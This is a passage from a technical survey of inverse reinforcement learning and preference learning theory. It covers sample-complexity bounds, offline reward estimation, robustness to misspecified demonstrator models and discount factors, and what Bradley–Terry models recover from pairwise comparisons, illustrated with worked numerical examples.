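The factor SA arises because the learner has to test every action in every state. The factor 1/ε² appears for the same reason as in coin tossing, where halving the error takes four times as many tosses. Two of the three factors of H arise because small errors in probability build up over an episode. In one of the tasks behind the bound, every action leads to a good state or a bad state with equal probability, except for one unknown action that reaches the good state slightly more often. The episode then stays in that state until the end, so an advantage of ε′ in probability can add about 2Hε′ to later reward. The demonstrator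 takes a different action, a₀. For a₀ to be optimal, its immediate reward must exceed the unknown action's by enough to compensate, so the learner has to find out which action that is. This requires measuring probabilities to an accuracy of about ε/H, which takes around H²/ε² queries for each state and action. The third H appears because the transition probabilities may be different at every step. If they stay the same, H³ becomes H².

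Inside the bracket, log(1/δ) grows with the confidence required, and S reflects the number of possible next states. If the learner were given the reward, it would need only the average value of the next state, which is a single number. But the compatible set contains many rewards, which lead to different values for the next states, so the learner needs the whole distribution over next states.

For H = 12, S = 100, A = 4, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.03, ignoring the theorem's constants gives about 7 billion queries. With the constants, the theorem shows only that the hardest tasks need at least about 1.5 million, or 245,000 if the transitions are the same at every step. Metelli and colleagues also prove that querying every state, action and step equally often is enough, and describe the two bounds as matching up to logarithmic factors. In this case, however, the number of queries they prove sufficient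 for that algorithm is roughly 600 billion, about 400,000 times the lower bound. The formulas are useful for predicting how the number of queries grows with H or S, but not for estimating how many a particular project needs.

The bound assumes that the learner already knows the demonstrator's policy, so all 1.5 million queries are for learning the transitions. If the demonstrator always takes the same action in a given state at a given step, the learner can find the policy with one demonstrator query for each combination of state and step, or 1,200 in this case. A project with an accurate simulator could run the transition queries on a computer.

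A demonstrator who alternates between equally good actions takes longer to learn from, because the learner has to notice the rarer ones. Their exact frequencies don't matter, since an optimal demonstrator never takes a bad action at all. Suppose the demonstrator takes each of these actions with probability at least π_min. The lower bound on the number of queries is then

SH log(1/δ) / ( 8 log(1/(1 − π_min)) ),

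which is about 5,000 here for π_min = 0.1 and 52,000 for π_min = 0.01. As π_min approaches zero the bound grows without limit, and the set becomes impossible to learn.

The only earlier lower bound that Metelli and colleagues know of, by Komanduru and Honorio, does count demonstrations. It shows that with S states, the learner needs on the order of S log S trajectories, or about 460 for 100 states if we ignore constants. But it applies to a simpler problem with two actions, where the learner only has to pick the right reward from a finite list.

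Extra assumptions about the reward, which researchers often add to reduce ambiguity, can make the set of compatible rewards harder to estimate. In one of Metelli and colleagues' examples, the reward depends only on the state. The demonstrator's action leads to state X with probability 50.1 percent and to state Y otherwise, while the alternative leads to each with probability 50 percent. The demonstrator's choice therefore implies that X is worth at least as much as Y. If the learner estimates 49.9 percent instead of 50.1, it concludes the opposite. A reward of +1 for X and −1 for Y is compatible with the true probabilities, but every reward in the estimated set differs from it by at least 1 for X or Y. This can happen however small the error in the probability is. If the reward may also depend on the action, a tiny bonus for the demonstrator's action compensates for the error, and the estimated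 set stays close to the true one.

### When the log is all there is

Few projects can query a demonstrator in any state they like. In *Offline Inverse RL*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) studied a learner with two fixed datasets, one from an optimal demonstrator and one from somebody who may have tried other actions too. They first relaxed the definition of compatibility, so that a reward is compatible if the demonstrator's policy earns the most under it from the start of the task, whatever the demonstrator would do in states that the policy never reaches.

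Even this larger set is impossible to learn from most logs, because it depends on the outcomes of actions that nobody tried. A learner can instead estimate a subset and a superset of it. The subset contains the rewards that make the demonstrator optimal in every environment consistent with the logs, and the superset contains those that do so in at least one. Lazzati and colleagues prove that no tighter subset or superset is learnable from such data.

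The maintenance book of an optimal manager shows the difference. It records engines that the manager kept at low mileage and replaced at high mileage, and nothing about the other two actions. Suppose the company knows the rewards of the two recorded actions and has an unlimited supply of these records. The rewards of the two untried actions then have these upper limits:

| Untried action | True reward | Limit in the subset | Limit in the compatible set | Limit in the superset |
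|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep at high mileage | 0.2 | −0.50 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Replace at low mileage | −0.5 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 1.47 |

The true reward is in the superset but not in the subset. The book doesn't rule out that keeping a high-mileage engine restores it to low mileage for free. If that happened, a manager who earned 0.2 for keeping the engine would never pay 0.5 to replace it.

This is a general problem with logs that contain only the demonstrator's own actions. Lazzati and colleagues prove that every reward in the subset then gives the demonstrator's action at least as much immediate reward as any alternative. An untried action might lead to exactly the same future as the demonstrator's, so a reward is certain to fit only if the demonstrator gives up no immediate reward under it. The subset therefore excludes the reward of anyone who gives up something now for a benefit later. Lazzati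 and colleagues conclude that learning a reward from such a log comes close to copying the behaviour. Data on other actions can remedy this. Once the learner knows where an alternative leads, and that it differs from where the demonstrator's action leads, the subset includes some rewards that favour the alternative in the short run.

The number of demonstrations needed in this setting doesn't depend on the accuracy ε. Because the demonstrator's policy is deterministic, the learner needs only one record of each situation the demonstrator ever reaches. If the rarest situation occurs in 1 percent of trajectories, about 300 trajectories give a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. The accuracy of the estimate depends on the second log, which supplies the transition probabilities.

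With finite logs, the estimated subset can include incompatible rewards. Lazzati and colleagues prevent this with an algorithm called PIRLO, which considers every environment within the margin of error. With high probability, its subset lies inside the compatible set and its superset contains the compatible set. PIRLO needs a larger second log, and the increase grows with the sixth power of H. An engineer can use the two sets to classify a reward from any source as compatible, incompatible, or undetermined by the data. Lazzati and colleagues tried this on highway driving data with rewards that people can interpret.

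### Large state spaces

All these bounds grow with the number of states, which is enormous or infinite in tasks like driving or flying a helicopter. In ordinary reinforcement learning, theorists avoid this problem by assuming structure. In a linear Markov decision process, for example, the transition probabilities and rewards are weighted sums of d known features, and the number of samples needed depends on d instead of the number of states.

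*Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) shows that this does not work for estimating the compatible set. Suppose a task has one step and two actions, where the first action earns the same unknown amount θ in every state and the second earns nothing. If the demonstrator takes the first action everywhere, θ can be anything from 0 to 1. If the demonstrator takes the second action in just one state, θ must be at most 0 in that state and at least 0 in the others, so it must be 0. A learner cannot rule out such an exception without checking every state, so it needs at least S queries to the demonstrator. The assumed structure limits the environment and the reward but not the demonstrator's policy.

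The example also suggests that the definition of compatibility is too strict. If one choice in a million is wrong under θ = 1, the demonstrator loses only a millionth of a unit on average, yet θ = 1 is incompatible, just like a reward under which every choice is wrong. Lazzati and colleagues make the same point with a person who chooses a muffin over a cake and a soup. One candidate reward gives 0.99 for the muffin, 1 for the cake and 0 for the soup. Another is the same except that it gives 0 for the muffin. Neither is compatible, because the cake is best under both, but the first clearly describes the person better.

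They therefore replace the yes-or-no definition with a measure,

noncompatibility of r = (best possible value under r) − (demonstrator's value under r).

This is the demonstrator's regret, measured by the candidate reward. It is 0.01 for the first reward in the muffin example and 1 for the second. The learner now takes one candidate reward at a time and decides whether that reward's noncompatibility is small enough, instead of describing an infinite set.

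The demonstrator's value under a given reward is an average over trajectories, so it can be estimated without data from every state. For one reward chosen in advance and H = 12, about 106,000 trajectories are enough to estimate this value to within 0.1 with 95 percent confidence, however many states there are. The best possible value depends on the transitions. In a linear environment, learning them well enough takes on the order of H⁵d/ε² · (d + log(1/δ)) samples, regardless of the number of states S. The same method works if the demonstrator is suboptimal by an amount within a known range. In a small, unstructured state space, the rate is of the same order as the lower bound for estimating the set, so the improvement appears only in large problems.

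A low noncompatibility does not bring the learner closer to the true reward. A reward of zero everywhere has a noncompatibility of zero. With H = 12 and a threshold of 0.1, every reward with all entries between −0.004 and 0.004 passes, because changing the policy changes the return by at most 0.1. These rewards include a scaled-down copy of the true reward with every sign reversed.

### Demonstrators who are still learning

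So far the demonstrator has followed a fixed policy. But someone new to a film service tries several genres before finding out that they like thrillers. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) asked what an observer can infer from such a person. The person learns from the reward they receive after each choice, but the observer sees only the choices.

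The weakest assumption is that the person's total regret after T choices, f(T), grows more slowly than T, so that the average regret per choice shrinks to zero. The observer can then do almost as well as the person simply by predicting that the person's most recent choice is the best one. In a task with a single state, the observer's total regret is at most 1 + f(T). With S states, the observer remembers the last choice in each, and the bound is S + f(T). For example, if the person's total regret is at most √T, then after 10,000 choices in a single state the person's regret is at most 100 and the observer's is at most 101.

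Under the same assumption, the observer cannot learn how much better one option is than another. Someone who always picks a thriller, for example, has no regret whether thrillers are better by 0.1 or by 1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that for any prediction method, there is a learner who meets this assumption but for whom the total error in the predicted rewards grows in proportion to T, so the average error never shrinks to zero.

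The observer can do better if the person is Boltzmann-rational with respect to their current estimates of the rewards, and those estimates converge to the truth. The frequencies of the person's choices then approach the Boltzmann probabilities for the true rewards, so an observer who tracks them can recover the sizes of the rewards. The observer also has to know the sum of the rewards over all options, because adding a constant to every reward leaves the choice probabilities unchanged.

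### Why no sample size is enough for every reward

Learning from frequencies becomes very slow when rewards are small, as in the example with the bus manager's rewards divided by 100. Skalse and Abate point out that a policy estimated from samples is a slightly perturbed version of the true one. They call a demonstrator model robust to perturbation if a small enough error in the policy guarantees a small error in the reward, measured by STARC distance. A model has this property exactly when rewards that are far apart always lead to policies that are far apart.

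They prove that no continuous model has it. A model is continuous if a slight change in the reward changes the action probabilities only slightly, as in the Boltzmann-rational and maximum-entropy models. For any positive margin of error in the policy, there are two rewards that rank all policies in opposite orders but whose demonstrators behave the same to within that margin. One such pair is any reward that makes some policies better than others and its negative, both scaled down far enough towards zero. STARC distance ignores scale, so the two rewards stay at the maximum distance of 1 as they shrink, while both demonstrators come to behave like someone who doesn't care what happens.

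The smallest case has one state and two actions. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with β = 1 takes the better action with probability σ(g), where g is the gap between the two rewards. The learner counts the choices and picks the more frequent action. To be right with 95 percent probability, it needs about this many observations:

| Reward gap g | How often the demonstrator takes the better action | Observations needed |
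|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 11 |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 1,100 |
| 0.01 | 50.25% | 108,000 |
| 0.001 | 50.025% | 11 million |

For small gaps the number is close to 10.8/g², so whatever sample size we fix in advance, some gap is too small for it.

This doesn't contradict the positive bounds, which measure error in absolute terms. A gap of 0.01 doesn't matter if each reward only has to be accurate to within 0.1. Regret is also an absolute measure. With 1,100 observations, the learner often picks the wrong action when the gap is tiny, but it loses little reward by doing so, and its expected regret is at most about 0.01 whatever the gap. Metelli and colleagues also assume an optimal demonstrator, whose behaviour jumps from one action to the other when the gap changes sign. The negative result doesn't apply to this model because it isn't continuous. Other assumptions also exclude difficult cases. The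 minimum probability π_min, for instance, rules out demonstrators whose informative actions are too rare to observe.

How reassuring the absolute bounds are depends on the unit of reward. With β fixed at 1, the demonstrator's noise sets this unit. A patient who finds two treatments hard to compare may choose between them almost at random. The model can represent this only as a tiny difference in reward, even though the patient may have a great deal at stake. Here the relative measure is closer to what matters, and the sample sizes in the table apply.

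Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their proof relies on rewards close to zero, which real people are unlikely to have. They prove that excluding such rewards by fixing the norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries) does not help. Potential shaping can make up the required norm without affecting behaviour, while the part of the reward that does affect behaviour stays as small as before. With one state and two actions, shaping adds the same amount to the reward for each action. For example, the rewards (10.01, 10) and (10, 10.01) have the same norm, about 14, but rank the actions in opposite orders. The demonstrator takes the first action 50.25 percent of the time under the first reward and 49.75 percent under the second.

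A useful restriction would have to set a minimum for the part of the reward that affects choices. In the two-action case, a learner that could rely on a gap of at least 0.1 would need only 1,100 observations. But that assumption is hard to check with 1,100 observations. If the gap is really 0.01, the learner will usually see frequencies that a gap of 0.1 could also have produced, and it will pick the worse action about 43 percent of the time.

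## Theorems on wrong demonstrator models

No standard demonstrator model fits real people exactly. Skalse and Abate point out that behavioural research suggests people discount delayed rewards hyperbolically (steeply at first and then more slowly) and weigh losses more heavily than gains. Better models can reduce the mismatch, but nobody expects them to eliminate it, so we need to know how much mismatch a learner can tolerate.

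In the engine example, a learner that mistook a maximum-entropy manager for a Boltzmann-rational one had a regret of 1.89, even with unlimited data. Two groups of researchers have proved more general results, which at first sight contradict each other. One group proved that an arbitrarily small error in the assumed discount factor can ruin the learnt reward. The other proved that the error in the learnt reward shrinks to zero as the model of the demonstrator improves.

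### What it means to tolerate a wrong model

As before, a learner that assumes f but sees data from g returns some reward R with f(R) = g(R\*). Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, first choose a standard for when two rewards count as equivalent. They then call f robust to misspecification with g if four conditions hold:

1. If f(R₁) = g(R₂), then R₁ and R₂ are equivalent.
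2. Every policy that g can produce is one that f can also produce.
3. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), then R₁ and R₂ are equivalent.
4. f and g differ for at least one reward.

In the first and most important condition, R₂ is the demonstrator's true reward and R₁ is any reward the learner might return. The learner therefore has to succeed for every possible true reward, whichever compatible reward it returns.

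The second condition ensures that some reward always fits the data. If a learner assumes that the manager does the same thing every time at a given mileage, and the log contains both actions at that mileage, then no reward fits. The learner's output then depends on the algorithm, and Skalse and Abate wanted results that hold for all algorithms.

The third condition requires the learner to succeed when its model is right. The model is wrong by assumption, but this condition rules out cases where the learner succeeds only by luck. Suppose f gives the same policy for two very different rewards, so the learner cannot tell those rewards apart when it sees that policy. If the real demonstrator happens never to follow that policy, the learner avoids the problem only by luck. The fourth condition just says that the model is wrong.

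Skalse and Abate used two standards of equivalence between rewards. The weaker standard requires two rewards to have the same optimal policies, and the stronger requires them to rank all policies identically. Both standards are all-or-nothing, so in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) they replaced "equivalent" with "at a STARC distance of at most ε" and called a model that meets the conditions ε-robust.

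Under either all-or-nothing standard, if a learner that wrongly assumes the demonstrator model f succeeds on data generated by g, then a learner that knew g would succeed too.

### Results for the three standard models

The optimality model tolerates no misspecification. In the model's most informative form, the learner assumes that the data show exactly which actions are optimal in each state. If the demonstrator's actions differ from the optimal ones for some true reward, the learner returns a reward that makes the observed actions optimal, so the optimal policies for that reward are wrong.

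Under the stronger standard, the model fails the third condition even without misspecification, because optimal behaviour doesn't determine the ranking of all policies. Similarly, under STARC distance, the model is not ε-robust to anything if ε is smaller than the largest distance between two of its compatible rewards. For the two-state engine, that distance is at least 0.79.

The Boltzmann-rational model does much better when only the best policy matters. A learner that uses it treats the most frequent action in each state as the best one, so it finds the right optimal policies from any demonstrator who takes every action sometimes and the optimal actions most often. Skalse and Abate prove that it succeeds with no other demonstrators. For example, suppose a manager makes the right choice 90 percent of the time at either mileage. A Boltzmann-rational manager would make more mistakes at high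 mileage, where less is at stake, but the learner still finds the best policy. The maximum-entropy manager from the earlier example doesn't meet the condition, because that manager replaces a high-mileage engine only 49 percent of the time.

If the whole ranking matters, the Boltzmann-rational model can be wrong only about the value of β. A learner that assumes β = 1 when the true value is 3 infers rewards three times too large, which doesn't affect the ranking. The true β may even depend on the reward, but it must be the same in every state. The 90 percent manager violates this, acting as if β were 2.1 at low mileage and 9.5 at high mileage. The learner therefore infers that a mistake loses the same amount of reward in both states, when a mistake at low mileage loses more than four times as much.

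This can reverse the ranking of two policies. The first policy never replaces an engine. The second always replaces it at high mileage and replaces it with probability 1/2 at low mileage. Under the true reward, starting from low mileage, the first policy is worth 3.45 and the second 1.12. Under the learnt reward, the first is 18 units worse than the best policy and the second is 9 units worse.

Skalse and Abate place the maximum-entropy model between the other two. When the goal is to recover the whole ranking of policies, the model is robust only to a wrong weight α. When the goal is to recover only the best policy, it is robust to any demonstrator who acts as a maximum-entropy agent would under some other reward with the same optimal policies. They found no simple way to recognise such demonstrators from their behaviour. The demonstrator's most frequent action is not a reliable test, because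 a maximum-entropy agent may itself choose a worse action more often than a better one.

For the engine, with β = 1 and α = 1 unless stated otherwise, unlimited data lead to these results:

| Learner's model | Real manager | Regret of the learnt best policy | STARC distance from the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational | Boltzmann-rational, β = 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Boltzmann-rational | Right 90 percent of the time | 0 | 0.34 |
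| Boltzmann-rational | Maximum causal entropy | 1.89 | 0.12 |
| Maximum causal entropy | Boltzmann-rational | 0 | 0.10 |

STARC distance is again a poor guide to the best policy. The only learnt reward that causes regret is much closer to the true reward than the one learnt from the 90 percent manager, which causes none.

Assuming maximum entropy looks safer than assuming Boltzmann rationality in the last two rows only because of the rewards used there. Skalse and Abate prove that when two models can produce the same set of policies, as these two can, either each tolerates the other or neither does under the all-or-nothing standards. The Boltzmann-rational model does not tolerate a maximum-entropy demonstrator, so the maximum-entropy learner must get the best policy wrong for some other rewards.

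When error in the reward is measured as a distance, Skalse and Abate give one condition that covers both noisy models. Either model is ε-robust exactly when the real demonstrator always behaves as the model predicts for some reward within ε of the true one. A wrong model is therefore tolerable only if its error is equivalent to a small error in the reward. They say this condition is hard to interpret, so they also study particular kinds of error, including small perturbations of the policy and wrong parameters.

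### Any error in the discount factor can mislead

All three models need a discount factor, and the right value is hard to know. Published estimates of how people discount the future vary widely, and algorithm designers often choose a value somewhat arbitrarily.

The 2023 paper proved that a learner with the wrong discount factor is not guaranteed to find exactly the right optimal policies. Skalse and Abate supposed that a small error would still give a similar ranking, but their 2024 paper proved that this is not guaranteed either. If potential shaping doesn't change the behaviour a model predicts, which is true of all three standard models, and actions affect the next state in at least one state, then the model is not ε-robust to any error in the discount factor for any ε below 0.5. A distance of 0.5 is large, since it is the distance between any informative reward and one that values all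 policies equally.

Their three-state example, discussed earlier as a transfer problem, shows why. A traveller can go straight to the destination and earn 1, or stop on the way, earning nothing on arrival at the stop and 2 on leaving it. The traveller's discount factor is 0.9, so the stop is worth 1.8 and an optimal traveller takes it. The learner wrongly assumes a discount factor of 0.89.

The true reward fits what the learner sees, but so does a reward of 890 for reaching the stop and −998 for leaving it. The two differ by a shaping term of 1,000. At the assumed discount factor of 0.89, the route through the stop is worth 1.78 under both rewards. At the traveller's real discount factor of 0.9, it is worth 1.8 under the true reward but 890 − 0.9 × 998 = −8.2 under the other. The second reward therefore undervalues the route by 10, which makes going straight look better.

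An engineer who uses 0.89 throughout avoids this problem but has the reverse one. A second traveller loses 900 on reaching the stop and gains 1,002 on leaving it. At 0.9, this traveller also values the stop at 1.8 and behaves exactly like the first. At 0.89, however, the stop is worth 1.78 under the first traveller's reward and −8.2 under the second's. Because both travellers behave the same way, the learner cannot give an answer that is right for both.

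The size of the error hardly matters. If the learner assumed 0.8999, a shaping term of 100,000 would produce the same shift.

Skalse and Abate prove the same result for errors in the transition probabilities, using successor redistribution instead of shaping. A learner that assumes 50 percent wear when the true figure is 51 percent may therefore return the earlier reward of 301 and −299, whose best policy is wrong.

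### A bound on the damage

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more hopeful conclusion from a different formulation of the problem. In their setting, a list of parameters θ determines the reward. In one of their tasks, θ is a single number, the position of a landing pad. The learner picks the parameters θ̃ that make the recorded actions most probable under its model. The error in the reward is the squared distance between θ̃ and the true parameters θ\*.

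They measure the error in the model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the demonstrator's action probabilities p and the assumed ones q:

D(p ‖ q) = Σ_a p(a) log( p(a) / q(a) )

This is zero when the two agree and grows as the model gives lower probability to what the demonstrator often does.

The first theorem is negative. For any task with continuous actions, any assumed model and any dataset, there is a demonstrator whose divergence from the model is as small as we like in every state and under every reward, yet the squared error in the inferred reward parameters is more than half the largest possible value. The theorem also requires each recorded action to be the demonstrator's most likely one, so the result doesn't depend on unlikely data.

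One example has a single state and actions between 0 and 1. The person prefers high actions when θ is near 1 and low actions when it is near 0. The dataset contains one action, which is exactly 1, so a Boltzmann-rational learner concludes that θ is near 1. But if θ is below 0.001, the real person is a billion times more likely than the model predicts to choose an action within a tiny interval around 1. Someone who knew this would conclude that θ is near 0.

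If the interval is 10⁻¹² wide, the person acts on the quirk only about three times in ten thousand, and the divergence is about 0.006. The quirk has to be exactly at the recorded action, and a fresh dataset would probably contain no trace of it. Hong and colleagues call the construction adversarial and unlikely to occur in practice. It also depends on continuous actions, where a very high peak in probability density can contain very little probability. Such a peak is impossible for the bus manager, who has only two actions.

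Their second theorem is positive. It assumes that both policies are strongly log-concave in the parameters. This means that the logarithm of each action's probability, plotted against θ, curves downwards everywhere at least as sharply as the parabola −(c/2)θ², for some c > 0. Then

E[ ‖θ̃ − θ\*‖² ] ≤ (2/c) × E_s[ D( true policy ‖ assumed policy ) ]

Both policies on the right-hand side are the ones for the true parameters, and the average is over the states the demonstrator visits. The bound is proportional to the divergence.

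With unlimited data, the learner chooses θ̃, the θ that maximizes the average log-probability of the observed actions. At θ\*, this average is below what a perfect model would achieve by exactly the divergence D, so the average at θ̃ can be at most D higher than at θ\*. But the average drops by at least (c/2)‖θ̃ − θ\*‖² between θ̃ and θ\*. This drop cannot exceed D, which gives the bound. The argument uses the curvature of only the learner's model.

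Hong and colleagues also state the bound for finite datasets, but their proof of that case has a gap. In one step, they treat the recorded actions as if the demonstrator had acted on θ̃ instead of θ\*. They also define the true parameters as those that best fit the same dataset under the true model, which leaves out ordinary sampling error. The bound is therefore best read as a claim about the limit of infinite data, like the theorems it seems to contradict.

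How useful the theorem is depends on c. Suppose there is one state with two actions, the learner assumes β = 1, and θ is the difference in reward between the actions. The factor 2/c is about 10 if θ can range from −1 to 1, 44 for −3 to 3, and 301 for −5 to 5. It grows because, when one action is much better, the demonstrator takes it almost every time, and their behaviour changes little as the difference increases. If the true difference is 1 and the demonstrator's real β is 1.1, the learner estimates θ as 1.1. The squared error is 0.01, and the theorem's upper bound for the range −3 to 3 is 0.04.

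### Wrong dynamics and wrong discounting

Two corollaries apply the bound to specific human biases. The demonstrator follows the maximum-entropy formula, but has mistaken beliefs about the environment or a discount factor different from the one the learner assumes. Let |A| be the number of actions and R_max the largest possible size of a reward.

People tend to overestimate their control over chance events. Hong and colleagues represent this by raising each transition probability to a power n and rescaling. With n = 2, someone whose action works 75 percent of the time believes that it works 90 percent of the time. For any such error in beliefs, they prove that

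D ≤ 2 |A| R_max Δ / (1 − γ)²

where Δ is the largest total difference, over all states and actions, between the believed and the assumed probabilities of the next states. In this example the difference is 0.3, since one probability rises by 0.15 and the others fall by 0.15 in total.

Short-sighted people discount the future more heavily than the learner assumes. If their discount factor is γ\* and the learner assumes γ̃, then

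D ≤ 2 |A| R_max |γ̃ − γ\*| / ( (1 − γ̃)(1 − γ\*) )

Both bounds approach zero as the error in the assumption does, but they are far too loose to use as estimates. For the engine, with a true discount factor of 0.9 and an assumed one of 0.89, the second bound is 3.6, while the actual divergence is about 0.000005. A divergence as large as 3.6 would arise if the manager always replaced the engine and the model gave replacing it a probability below 3 percent. To reduce the bound to 0.01, the learner would need to know the discount factor to within about 0.000025.

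### Why the two lines of work don't contradict each other

For the same small error in the discount factor, one theorem rules out any useful guarantee and the other provides one, because the two theorems make different assumptions about which rewards the learner may return.

The travel example needed a second reward that differed from the first by a shaping term of 1,000. Rewards that differ only by shaping give the same assumed policy, and therefore the same probability of the recorded actions. The log-probability is flat along a line of such rewards, so no positive c exists and the positive theorem doesn't apply. The same is true of rewards that differ only by successor redistribution. Hong and colleagues also assume that a single θ fits best, which separately excludes these directions.

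In the engine example, suppose a maximum-entropy learner knows every reward except the replacement cost, which is really 0.5. It can no longer return 301 and −299, because it can adjust only the cost. If it assumes a discount factor of 0.89 instead of 0.9 and has unlimited data from a maximum-entropy manager, its best estimate of the cost is about 0.49. If it assumes 50 percent wear when the truth is 51, the estimate moves by less than 0.001. Even with an assumed discount factor of 0.5, it estimates 0.24. All of these estimates are well inside the range from 0 to 1.11 that gives the right replacement schedule, so an engineer who then plans with the correct discount factor and rate of wear has no regret.

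Limiting the size of rewards also helps, though less. If every reward in the travel example must lie between −1 and 1, the shaping term can be at most 2, and an error of 0.01 in the discount factor shifts the value of the stop by at most 0.02. The best route changes only if the values of the two routes were already within 0.02 of each other. However, this bounds the error only in absolute terms. If all the traveller's real concerns are worth 0.001, a shift of 0.02 still outweighs them, and STARC distance, which ignores scale, can be as large as before.

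The two groups also measure error differently. When the demonstrator's β was 1.1 instead of 1, the parameter was wrong by 0.1, but the STARC distance was zero because the ranking of policies hadn't changed. Skalse and Abate object to measuring error by parameters because numerically close rewards can rank policies in opposite orders. Hong and colleagues chose parameter distance because the engineer may use the reward in an unknown new environment, where even a small disagreement between rewards could have large effects. They suggest better measures of similarity as future work.

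### How plausible the assumptions are

The assumption that there is a single best answer is plausible when an engineer has chosen a few parameters by hand, such as a replacement cost or the position of a landing pad. It is false for a full reward table, as the theorems on infinite data showed, and for an ordinary neural network, because swapping two hidden units changes the list of parameters without changing the function they compute. Hong and colleagues concede that the assumption is "rather strong" and say they made it to keep ambiguity separate from wrong models. The negative theorems suggest that the two are hard to separate, because ambiguity is what makes a small modelling error harmful.

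Strong log-concavity is harder to judge. Roughly, it requires that once an action has become less attractive as a parameter rises, it never becomes more attractive again. Someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because chocolate has got better. But Hong and colleagues give a counterexample on a three-by-three grid, where moving up from the centre is worth θ or 10 − θ, whichever is larger. Up is the best move when θ is at most 4 or at least 6, but not in between. A learner that sees the agent move up can explain it by either a low θ or a high one. If the two explanations fit about equally well, a tiny error in the model can move the estimate from one end of the range to the other. The condition held well enough in their experiments for the predicted pattern to appear, but they warn that anyone who relies on the bound where the condition fails could get a catastrophically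 wrong reward without noticing.

Skalse and Abate make almost no assumptions about the reward, so their results are pessimistic. A single pair of rewards is enough to make a model count as not robust, even if both contain implausible entries in the hundreds. As with transfer to new environments, the theorems rule out a guarantee but don't predict how wrong a typical learner will be. Restricting the allowed rewards can remove some of the negative results. In an extreme case from their earlier paper, the learner knows that only one transition has a non-zero reward. An error in the discount factor can then be harmless, because the discount factor no longer affects which policies are optimal.

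### Exact fits and nearest fits

The second condition for robustness, that some reward must fit the data exactly, also departs from practice, since real algorithms usually return the nearest fit. In the example where only the replacement cost is unknown, no cost reproduces both of the manager's replacement rates if the learner assumes 0.89. The model therefore counts as not robust, although the learner's estimate is off by less than 0.01.

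Skalse and Abate discuss a similar case, in which the learner assumes that the manager is Boltzmann-rational but the manager never makes a mistake. This is impossible under the learner's model, which gives every action a nonzero probability. They expect most sensible algorithms to treat the actions the manager never takes as very rare, and think this part of the condition could then be dropped.

For the optimality model, the result depends on what "nearest" means. If a noisy manager sometimes takes each action at each mileage, the only exact explanation is that all actions are equally good, so the learnt reward is useless. Maximum likelihood gives the same result, because under any other reward a single mistake in the log has probability zero. But a learner that minimises the number of unexplained decisions would treat the most common action in each state as optimal. For the Boltzmann-rational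 manager, this gives the right replacement schedule, so a model that allows no mistakes can still work well if the learning algorithm tolerates them.

An imperfect fit can also warn the engineer that the model is wrong. A Boltzmann-rational or maximum-entropy learner with a full reward table can reproduce any policy that sometimes takes every action, so it fits perfectly however wrong its model is. If the learner can adjust only the replacement cost, a wrong discount factor leaves a discrepancy. When it assumes a discount factor of 0.5, its best fit predicts that the manager replaces 47 percent of high-mileage engines, while the true rate is 49 percent, a difference that would start to show in a log of several thousand decisions. When it assumes 0.89, the prediction is within a tenth of a percentage point of the true rate, and the engineer would need millions of decisions to notice, but the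 error in the estimated cost is then also very small.

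## Theorems and simulations on pairwise comparisons

It is harder for a wrong model to fit comparisons perfectly than to fit demonstrations perfectly. Ten responses to one prompt form 45 pairs, and each pair has its own probability that people prefer the first response to the second. A Bradley–Terry model has only nine independent score differences to match these probabilities. When no scores match all 45, developers usually fit the model anyway, and training still converges to some set of scores.

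### When scores can represent preferences

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar work out when an exact match is possible in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* Let P(x, y, y′) be the share of records in which people saw prompt x and preferred response y to response y′. Scores can reproduce the preferences exactly if and only if some positive function h satisfies

P(x, y, y′) / P(x, y′, y) = h(x, y) / h(x, y′)

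for every pair of responses that people compare. The score of a response is then log h(x, y).

The condition is easier to check using log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of preferring the first response to the probability of preferring the second. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds equal the difference between the two scores, and these differences cancel around any loop: (a − b) + (b − c) + (c − a) = 0. Conversely, *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) proves that if the log-odds add up to zero around every loop of compared responses, some set of scores fits exactly. For example, if people prefer A to B 60 percent of the time and B to C 60 percent of the time, scores can fit exactly only if people prefer A to C about 69 percent of the time.

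A data set with only one pair per prompt contains no loops, so a table with a separate score for each response can always fit it, but such a table would be useless for new prompts. A neural reward model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so conflicts can also arise between prompts, and the loop condition doesn't detect those.

Pukdee and colleagues also describe a way of collecting data that guarantees a match. For each prompt, the developer draws the winning response from one distribution, p₊, and independently draws the losing one from another, p₋. The Bradley–Terry score is then log( p₊(y | x) / p₋(y | x) ). Data has this form when a strong language model writes all the "good" responses and a weak one writes all the "bad" ones. Suppose the strong model uses bullet points in 40 percent of its responses, the weak model uses them in 10 percent, and the responses don't differ in any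 other way. A response with bullet points then scores log 4 = 1.39, and one without scores log(0.6/0.9) = −0.41. These scores fit the data perfectly, but they only reflect how often each model uses bullet points, and nobody has judged whether bullet points help the reader.

If a developer instead makes each winning response by editing the losing one, the two responses are no longer independent. Pukdee and colleagues treat this dependence as a warning that the Bradley–Terry model may be wrong, but dependent data can also satisfy the loop condition, so it isn't proof.

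### The closest Bradley–Terry model

To see what training converges to when no scores fit, take a pair that makes up a share w of the data. Let ω be the probability that people prefer its first response, and let q be the probability that the model predicts. The pair contributes

−w [ ω log q + (1 − ω) log(1 − q) ] = w H(ω) + w D(ω ‖ q)

to the average training loss. Here H(ω) is the entropy of people's choices and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the real preference and the predicted one. Training can't change H(ω), so minimising the loss means minimising

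Σ w D(ω ‖ q)

over all pairs. With unlimited data, training therefore converges to the Bradley–Terry model closest to people's preferences, with each pair weighted by how often people compare it.

If some set of scores fits every pair exactly, all the divergences can be zero at once, and the weights make no difference as long as the comparisons link all the responses. If no set of scores fits exactly, reducing the error on one pair increases it on another, and the pairs that people compare more often have more influence on the result.

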